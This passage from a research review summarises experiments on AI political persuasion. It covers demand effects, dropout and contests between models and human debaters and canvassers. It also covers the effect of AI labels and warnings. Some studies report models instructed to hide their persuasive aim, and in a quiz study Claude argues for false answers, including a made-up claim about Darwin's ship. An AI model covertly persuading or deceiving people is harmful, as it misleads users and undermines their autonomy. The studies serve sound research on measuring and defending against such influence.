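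Registration also lets readers see when researchers depart from their plan. Chen, Kalla and Le had planned to combine their second experiment's results using a method that assumes each model has the same effect on every issue. They switched to one that allows the effect to vary, and say that their conclusions do not depend on the choice. The switch left wide margins of error, from about 9 to 29 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unlikely that they made it to get a more impressive result.

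### Demand effects

None of these safeguards removes demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers want and answer to please them. Using models that argue opposite sides reduces these effects no better than an active control, because participants can still guess the wanted answer from the side their model argues.

The researchers did try to make their purpose less obvious. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. According to the peer-review file, Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. This probably made the purpose harder to guess, but it may also have made people trust the arguments more than they would have trusted an open advocate's. These two effects would push the result in opposite directions, and the trial provides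 no way to separate them.

In Britain, many participants probably already knew the purpose of the research. About 45% of responses came from people who had taken part before, calculated from the numbers of responses and participants. Each session ended with a debriefing explaining that the researchers wanted to know whether talking to a model would change political views, and returning participants had presumably read it.

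Knowing a study's purpose may affect participants' answers less than one would expect. Researchers can test for demand effects directly by telling a random group of participants what they hope to find and checking whether the measured effect grows. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, using five experimental designs from political science and more than 12,000 participants. The information did not change the effects, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently change them.

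That result is reassuring, but it came from survey experiments without a chatbot. In a conversation, people may want to please both the researchers and the partner who has just listened to them. A direct test would need one group told that the researchers expect agreement and another told that they expect resistance, but none of the three projects included such groups.

Everyone who chatted with a model arguing for a policy received roughly the same hint about the study's purpose, yet the effects differed by several points depending on the model and its instructions. Obliging answers alone would not easily produce that pattern. This indirect evidence is stronger for the differences between models than for the whole effect, since politeness could add the same amount to every model's result. It also assumes that a more forceful model does not make the study's purpose more obvious.

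The American presidential trial suggests a limit on any fixed amount that participants add out of politeness. The models there argued for a candidate for three rounds and moved the main scale by about three points. If participants routinely added eight or nine points out of politeness, they should have done so in this trial too. The limit is rough, because a Harris supporter may be willing to please a chatbot about drug laws but not about Trump. Part of the effect in the British trials also remained a month later, which is hard to attribute to politeness.

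### Dropout and screening

Some groups in these trials also lost more people than others. In the second British study, 1.5% of the control group left before the final questions, compared with 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5. In the third, the figures were 2.0% for the control group and 4.5% for Grok 3. In groups of more than a thousand, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Dropout rates were similar across the eight instructions, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

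Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked their results by treating everyone who left as unmoved, but some of those people might have moved away from the model's position. We can bound the resulting error by removing another 3.5% of the control group, to match the losses under GPT-4.5. Suppose the control group's average rating was 50. If everyone removed had given a rating of 0, the average of those remaining would rise by 1.8 points, and the estimated effect would fall by the same amount. If everyone removed had given 100, the effect would rise by 1.8 points. The calculation assumes that anyone willing to finish a chat with GPT-4.5 would also have finished the control group's chat about cats. An error of this size would leave most of a ten-point effect intact, but it could account for a difference of one or two points between models.

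Similar dropout rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people could leave each group. In the American presidential trial, 2,457 people completed the first set of questions and 2,306 finished. One referee asked whether those who stayed might be more open to language models. The researchers replied, in the peer-review file, that the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups had lost similar shares. But Trump supporters might have left the pro-Harris group while equal numbers of Harris supporters left the pro-Trump group, leaving each model with an audience more sympathetic to its candidate. The better evidence is that the people who finished in each group had similar candidate preferences at the start, which makes a large imbalance of this kind unlikely. The researchers could not see when people left because the software saved only complete conversations.

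Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked recruits what one thing they would change about the world, and a model rejected those whose answers were incoherent. Because this screening came before recruits were assigned to groups, it could not make the groups unequal, but it does limit the result to people who are willing and able to write a sensible paragraph.

The first referee's main worry about the election trials was that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. The researchers agreed and added a warning to the article. Their exploratory analysis gives the worry some support, because effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people more involved in politics. However, the effects were still significant among people with little trust in AI, so trust in AI cannot explain all of them.

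### Treatments that change several things at once

Random assignment can show that a treatment worked without showing which part of it was responsible. Compared with a 200-word message, a conversation is interactive, lasts longer and contains more arguments. Any of these differences could account for the roughly three extra points in the British trials. Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments much the same across formats and found no clear advantage for conversation. Conversation may help mainly by letting the model present more material, which would explain the disagreement, but this is a guess because the two projects also differed in country, issues and models.

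Comparisons with advertising raise the same difficulty. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words, and the participant had to respond to them. A video of 30 to 60 seconds contains 75 to 150 words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, so the chatbot had at least four times as many words to make its case. The experiment shows that a longer, interactive message beat the advertisement. To learn whether a chatbot argues better, researchers would have to match the length. Speed may also contribute, since a model can produce a page of tailored evidence within seconds. Testing this would require a version that gives the same replies more slowly.

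An instruction to use a particular strategy can also change other parts of the conversation. Under the deep canvassing instruction, named after a door-to-door campaigning technique, the model was supposed to ask about the person's views first and argue only once it understood them. This leaves less time for arguments in a chat of about seven turns, so the strategy's weak performance in Britain may be due more to starting the arguments late than to any weakness in listening as a method.

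The strongest dispute of this kind during the review concerned experiments in Canada and Poland in which the researchers told some models to avoid facts and evidence. Persuasion fell, and the researchers concluded that facts were key to persuasion. But the instruction also banned critical thinking, alternative explanations and any persuasion based on reasons. A referee called it "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the models had written. In one of the researchers' examples in the peer-review file, the model compares Carney to an experienced captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a skilled gardener.

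These texts are coherent, contrary to the suspicion that the models had produced nonsense. But they don't isolate the effect of facts, because the researchers found that the models also anticipated fewer objections, did less to make people think, and told more stories. Chen, Kalla and Le raise a similar concern, that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation generally. The experiment does show that reasoned argument with evidence persuaded people more than vague praise and metaphor did.

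The conversations themselves are also hard to interpret, because the participant influences what the model writes. Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition or phone a representative, were most strongly associated with attitude change. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree, so the change of mind may have come first. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

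### What the three projects jointly support

The best-supported finding is that a conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side moves people's stated attitudes towards that side. Lin and colleagues' work and the British trials share some researchers, but Chen, Kalla and Le found the same effect separately, using different models and a different measure. Neither dropout nor any plausible amount of politeness from participants seems enough to explain the larger effects.

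The size of the shift is much less settled. It ranged from about three points on the choice between Harris and Trump to 26 points among British participants who opposed the position being argued and faced the most persuasive combinations. A figure from one of these trials is therefore a poor predictor of the shift on another topic, even among people who would take part in the same kind of conversation.

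## Contests between language models and human persuaders

The trials described so far compared chatbots with neutral conversations, written messages and advertisements. They did not test whether a person in the chatbot's place would have changed opinions as much. Several teams have run contests to find out, in which software randomly assigns some participants to talk to a model and others to a human persuader. A contest needs rules about who the human persuaders are, what they can earn, what they know and how long they have to write. Most of these rules help one side, so a result such as "the model won by six points" is hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

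### A timed debate against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an early contest between human persuaders and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans from Prolific took part in 600 debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Software paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and assigned sides at random. The debaters had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political party.

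GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them, raising the odds of greater agreement by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If we ignore ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who did not.

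The article originally concluded that having details about participants made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details is 0.07, not 0.04, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The corrected result is easier to reconcile with the British trials, where information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

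Several rules put the humans at a disadvantage. They earned about $3 whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many had to defend a side they did not believe in. Their disbelief may not have mattered much, because GPT-4 with the participants' details was still more persuasive when Salvi and colleagues kept only the human opponents who agreed with their assigned side, although the uncertainty range for its advantage was then 6% to 367%. The time limit probably mattered more, because a human who received a participant's details had to read them, think of a way to use them and type the argument within the same four minutes as everyone else.

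Other rules also limited GPT-4. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences per stage, so the humans wrote more than it did. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, explains that they also excluded topics that people would need to look up data to debate, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. A model's factual knowledge helps less in a debate about school uniforms. Under these rules, GPT-4 without the details could not clearly beat online recruits.

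The debate format had each participant argue against the opponent's position for ten minutes, and people who argue for something often become more attached to it. In every condition except GPT-4 with the details, participants tended to finish further from the opponent's side than they had started. The experiment therefore partly measured which opponent hardened people's views least, an issue that doesn't arise when the person being persuaded simply chats.

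### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for results. (The paper is also known by the name of Philipp Schoenegger, a joint lead author.) In February 2025, they recruited 888 Americans to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

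Every participant received £5. The 50 most successful persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers received another £10, so both groups had an incentive to do well. The questions included ordinary trivia, forecasts such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, and questions with a made-up wrong answer, such as whether it was the Incas or the "Shiamesh" who had no written language.

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuader |
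|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the right answer when steered towards it | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers chose the wrong answer when steered towards it | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy from steering towards right answers | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in accuracy from steering towards wrong answers | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

The first two rows show how often people followed the persuader, including people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. (For forecasts, Liu and colleagues used the recent trend in place of the right answer in these two rows.) The last two rows measure persuasion better because they compare accuracy with the 70.2% scored by people who took the quiz alone.

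Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Part of this difference comes from the design. When people already get 70% right, a truthful persuader can add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one can take away 70. After Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's lead for right answers shrank from 3.5 to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Its lead for wrong answers stayed at about ten points.

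One trivia question was about the *Beagle*, the ship Charles Darwin sailed on. A human persuader falsely told the quiz taker that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude falsely said it was the *Endeavour*, a real ship, and that people confused it with the *Beagle* because Darwin had written about beagles.

The bonus made this a better test than the debate, but it may not have made the humans try very hard. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, even though the researchers had told Claude to be very concise. Only about one persuader in seven could win the £10, so the average persuader could expect a bonus of about £1.40.

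A second experiment replaced Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and included no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using the trivia and invented-answer questions that both quizzes included. People followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek's lead was clear only for wrong answers, where people followed it 34.7% of the time and humans 28.2%. Even that difference could partly reflect who took part, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments.

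The number of questions also affected the result. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human. The lead then fell by about one point per question, to roughly four points by the tenth, while the humans' success stayed flat. A contest with only one question would have shown a much larger advantage. If the decline had continued at the same rate, which nobody tested, the lead would have disappeared at about the fourteenth question.

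Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Sometimes a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument, and presumably concluded that Claude was unreliable. After this happened, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1% compared with 60.0%). This suggests that people learned to discount Claude's advice, and that the gap didn't arise only because these people knew more or were harder to persuade.

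### Quiz answers and contested opinions

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changing an answer in their quiz had few social consequences, which may have made persuasion easier. A quiz taker who knows nothing about Darwin's ship has no reason to prefer one answer. A partner's confident statement is then evidence, and following it is reasonable if the partner is more likely to know. Opinions on a subject like road charges are different, because a driver may stand to lose money and may have friends who would be surprised by a change of mind.

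However, the quiz also paid people to reject falsehoods. In a trial about opinions, someone who moves a slider by ten points because of a false claim loses no money. Quizzes could therefore overstate or understate how easily a model could change a contested opinion. They are probably most informative about the factual beliefs that support an opinion. If a chatbot convinces the driver that road charges would halve the cost of commuting, the driver may then support the policy, but a quiz tests only whether the driver believes the claim.

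The decline over ten questions may not carry over either. People knew some of the answers, so they could catch Claude in what looked like a mistake, and they discounted what it said afterward. They seem to catch far fewer mistakes on policy questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

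The quiz also gave persuaders the correct answer, or a recent trend for the forecasts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which such help made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 far outperformed humans when persuaders could see the state of the bot they had to persuade, but it struggled to find out that state when it was hidden. It did much better when people took the bot's place, perhaps because people volunteer information that a persuader would otherwise have to ask for.

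### The average of the early contests

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the contests available by May 2025. It covered seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 usable comparisons, including the debate with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude. On average, models and humans were almost equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 0.6 points, or about three at the upper end of the range.

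The average is nearly zero probably because models won some contests and lost others, not because every contest was close. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between the contests rather than chance. They tested whether the model, the topic or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained these differences, but none clearly did when examined alone.

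In an analysis that included format, topic and model together, conversations favoured language models over human persuaders by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did. Health topics favoured language models by 0.22 more than political topics did, and GPT-4 models did better than Claude models by 0.24. These three factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. The same analysis implies that the older GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

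The odd result probably comes from having too little data. The analysis estimates six quantities from 12 comparisons, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. The effects of model, format and topic are also hard to separate. Every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversations, so only GPT-4 appeared in both formats. But its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. Estimating the effect of conversation therefore requires first estimating the effect of topic, mostly from studies of other models.

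A model's speed is an advantage in conversation but not in single messages, where the reader sees only the finished text. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 people messages written by GPT-4 or by human persuasion experts. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues. That is impressive for a model of its age, but later models were consistently more persuasive than experts in live conversation.

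### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the early contests were often amateurs with little to gain, and skilled people who cared about winning might have done much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues designed three studies to address this, using much newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. A fourth study was about donations to charity.

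The researchers recruited five groups of human persuaders:

- ordinary people from Prolific;
- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament;
- elite debaters who had competed at world championships;
- elite debaters who had used a coaching tool;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The elite debaters and canvassers had much stronger incentives than the people in the earlier contests. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. Before the first study, each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants but did not learn how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

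The models beat every group, including the ordinary recruits and the tournament winners. They moved opinion by 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, whose own effect was 6.9 points. Among the conversations that participants later rated again in a follow-up survey, the immediate effect was 12.9 points for the models and 7.3 for all human persuaders combined, a gap of 5.6.

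Coaching helped somewhat. The tool let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the model would have written at important moments. The gap for coached debaters was 4.1 points, the smallest for any human group. The tool may not explain all of the improvement of about two points, because the uncoached and coached results come from different studies. The first study had 56 debaters and the second had 43, who may have been more motivated or more skilled.

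No individual human did better than the models either. Persuaders within each group seem to have been very similar, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the group's average would still have been more than four points behind the models. However, each elite debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to identify one exceptional persuader with confidence.

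Champion debaters and fundraising canvassers trailed the models by almost the same amount. If the gap were due to skill in argument, the debaters should have come much closer than the canvassers, who were arguing about policy in an unfamiliar format. One possible reason for the similar results is that neither group's experience quite suited the task, since competitive debaters learn to win over judges and canvassers mostly talk to people aloud. Another is that something common to all the humans limited them, and typing is an obvious candidate.

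### Slowing the model down

An elite debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the models sent 294 words in less than a second. At those lengths, six replies total about 320 words from the debater and 1,760 from the model.

In their second study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to models that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. The delay was easy to program, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day according to the formula

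next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words. This method matches the overall averages, but not each message, so some participants received longer messages than a debater would have written and others received shorter ones.

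| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Gap to unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted model | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

With the restriction, the model lost 4.2 points, which was almost exactly its advantage over the coached debaters. Software assigned participants at random to the restricted or unrestricted model, so the restriction must have caused the loss.

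But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A participant who received six replies from the restricted model spent about nine minutes waiting. Some may have lost interest or started doing something else, and enjoyment ratings did fall by 6.4 points. To find out which change mattered, researchers would need to test one model that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short ones immediately.

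The tie also applies only to coached debaters. Uncoached debaters wrote messages of almost the same length and at almost the same speed as the restricted model, yet they trailed the unrestricted model by nearly two points more than the restricted model did. This comparison is across two studies, and the difference could be partly due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that the restricted model still argued slightly better than an uncoached champion, and that coaching was enough to make up the difference.

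### What the number of claims can explain

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think length and speed matter because they let a model make more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted models. Information density was also the best predictor of persuasion in the British trials of 2024 and 2025.

Participants' ratings fit this account. The restriction lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood fell by only 6.8 points, and participants found the restricted model more human. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

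That figure describes differences between group averages, which vary much less than individual conversations do. It doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the variation in how far individual people move. With only 13 groups, anything else that rises with the number of claims, such as the number of words or the polish of the writing, would also tend to fit well. The researchers did find that persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

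They also compared humans and models while statistically holding the number of claims constant. The remaining difference was about one point in one version of the analysis and about one and a half points in the opposite direction in another. Neither was clearly different from zero, as we would expect if the number of claims explained most of the models' advantage. But as in the earlier British trials, no one assigned the number of claims at random. The analysis also has to estimate how persuasive humans would be if they made as many claims as an unrestricted model, which people typing 54 words at a time can rarely do.

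Suppose, though, that the drop in the number of claims explains the restriction's whole effect. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each halving would reduce persuasion by roughly 2.6 points. The first ten claims would then add much more than the last ten, and a human would gain a lot from fitting in even a few more.

Even then, we would not know why claims persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list several possibilities. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last would be the most worrying, because it does not require the claims to be good. It has some support, since accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims did.

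In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more confident words, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and that this appeared to explain part of its success. In the newer contests, the models used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' advantage. Confidence may matter more when a quiz taker has at most three minutes to decide whom to believe than in a longer policy discussion, where evidence may matter more. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many ways. The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations, but they still trailed the models by 6.0 points.

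### Choosing a fair comparison

Equalizing speed is the right choice for a researcher who wants to know whether models argue better, because faster writing could otherwise explain a difference in persuasiveness. With speed equalized, the best human persuaders drew with the models. The draw may even overstate the humans' relative skill, since the debaters had practised writing short messages for hours while the models received little more than a word limit.

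The restriction makes little sense for a researcher who wants to know what happens when someone uses a model to persuade people, because nobody who pays for a chatbot will make it wait 92 seconds before each reply. Speed is one of the model's abilities, just as its encyclopedic memory is. On this view, the six-point gap is the relevant result, and the tie understates how persuasive a deployed model would be.

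But the same argument applies to the humans, because the contest restricted them too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit AI-written text, and persuaders could not start typing while their partner was writing. Both rules helped control the comparison, but a campaign worker who answers messages all day would have paragraphs ready on the most common objections and could paste one in within seconds. If speed and length explain most of the gap, these rules would make it too large. A better test of how humans persuade in practice would let them use their own prepared answers.

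Communicating by text also restricts human persuaders, because people speak much faster than they type. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. A model speaking aloud would have to slow down to roughly the same rate for the listener to follow. The gap might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, although none of these contests tested this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point to earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But that research examined how the medium affects a message, not how much a persuader can say in the time available.

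The persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Much everyday persuasion comes from friends, relatives, doctors or colleagues, whose opinions count partly because of who they are. A two-line message from a friend might be more persuasive than 300 words from a stranger. The contests show that models can be more persuasive than hired strangers by text, which is the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding whether to replace its paid staff. They provide much less evidence about whether a chatbot could have more influence than the people someone already trusts.

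## Whether people know they are being persuaded

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a model. Participants in persuasion trials often lack information about their partner, which affects where a trial's result applies. They may know that the partner is an AI, that it is meant to persuade them, or that it may be biased, without knowing the other two. For example, someone can know that ChatGPT is a machine and think it has a left-wing slant without suspecting that a campaign has told it to argue for road charges.

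Most trial participants know or guess that they are talking to an AI, as does anyone who opens a chatbot app. But a model could also run a social media account under a human name. A trial would overestimate that account's influence if people defer to machines, and underestimate it if they trust other people more.

Trials usually hide the intent to persuade from participants. If this leaves them less guarded than voters who hear from a declared campaign, the trial overestimates what the campaign could achieve. But people in a paid study of political opinions may be more suspicious than someone asking an assistant for help at home, in which case the trial underestimates the assistant's influence.

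Researchers also tend not to tell trial participants about the model's politics. A model that politicians have attacked as hostile to one party may persuade that party's supporters less in ordinary use than in a trial. People who think it shares their outlook might trust it more.

### Believing that the partner is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people this weakens persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 British adults, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-based instruction that had worked best in the earlier British trials. All participants were told that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Some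 saw no AI label. Others saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and banners repeating the message throughout it.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. Because a small study can easily miss a real difference, the researchers had planned a stricter test in advance, which showed that any effect of the label was probably smaller than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but they probably learned nothing new from it, since 98–99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

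That experiment can't show what happens when people believe their partner is human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. The researchers described the same model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much participants' beliefs weakened.

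Other experiments found differences, but in opposite directions. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or has one that is fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to persuade it.

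*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports evidence against this explanation. People who thought their partner was an AI felt a greater threat to their freedom and considered the partner less neutral. If anything, they seem to have argued back slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a model. Belief fell further among those who thought the model was human.

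The kind of human people had in mind may explain some of this disagreement. Boissin and colleagues presented the partner as an expert, whose authority could offset any advantage a machine has, while Tomaino's participants pictured someone like themselves. The topics also differed. The best time to exercise is partly a matter of taste, so people's own objections may count for more there than in an argument about evidence. Nobody has varied both the topic and the supposed partner in one experiment, so there is not yet a good reason to adjust a trial's estimate up or down based only on who or what participants believed their partner was.

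### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same badge on a longer card. A highlighted box on the card stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The card also quoted part of the chatbot's instructions and stated that the chatbot had been told to hide this aim and would use facts and expert opinions.

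In this group, opinions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. The model had no information about which card a person had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments. People who had read the longer card argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points less warmly. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it, effects that the AI label alone did not have. But they did not leave the conversation sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no card.

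The true reduction may be larger than half. The study had no group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so its figures are only before-and-after changes. If two points of each change would have happened anyway, as in the invented trial of road charges, the model's effects would be 10.6 and 4.3 points, a reduction of 59%. On the other hand, people who have just read such a card may conclude that the researchers expect them to resist, and this demand effect would exaggerate the benefit of any warning.

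Few persuaders would disclose their instructions, but a general warning can apply to any chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, people who saw a warning changed their views 48% less than people who did not (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Their overall trust in generative AI did not clearly fall.

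Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take. Their views moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so naming the side might have a modest benefit that the experiment did not detect.

The 48% figure is rough because it depends on how the researchers average across topics. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points, and warnings reduced that shift by an average of 2.1 points, or only a quarter. The 8.4 is itself very uncertain, with a range from 0.5 to 16.3.

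Some of the movement in people's views was probably regression to the mean, because the model argued against the initial view of everyone except people near the middle of the scale. A warning can't prevent regression to the mean, so it must have reduced persuasion by a larger percentage than it reduced the total movement.

### Warning of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied how people respond when they think a model favours the other party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic views that most academic economists reject, such as the view that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, argued for the economists' position over three rounds.

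Before the chat, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen;
- a notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed;
- the same warning, with details linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

The details about Altman were true in both versions, because he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign and to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

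Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after the blank screen, by 0.93 after the partisan warning, and by 0.86 after the version with Altman. The two warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. After the blank screen, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. The general notice about bias had almost no effect, and the margin of error rules out a reduction in persuasion of more than about 17%.

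People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued with the model more. This fits with what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported about their own thoughts, and it suggests that warnings work partly by making people come up with objections.

The ineffective notice looks similar to Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which worked well, but it presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. Orchinik and Rand warned that a model may have motives and that someone may have prompted it to manipulate. People may discount a model more when they suspect a motive than when they suspect an error. Directly comparing the two texts would test this.

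### Announcing the intent in arguments about conspiracy theories

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found no clear benefit from disclosure. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to learn why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A model restated it in a form the participant could rate from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then argued against it. The first experiment compared a standard conversation with versions that changed one feature at a time.

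| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Researchers announce that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Model has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| Model has instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

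Only the version without evidence and reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, so regression to the mean explains little of the effect.

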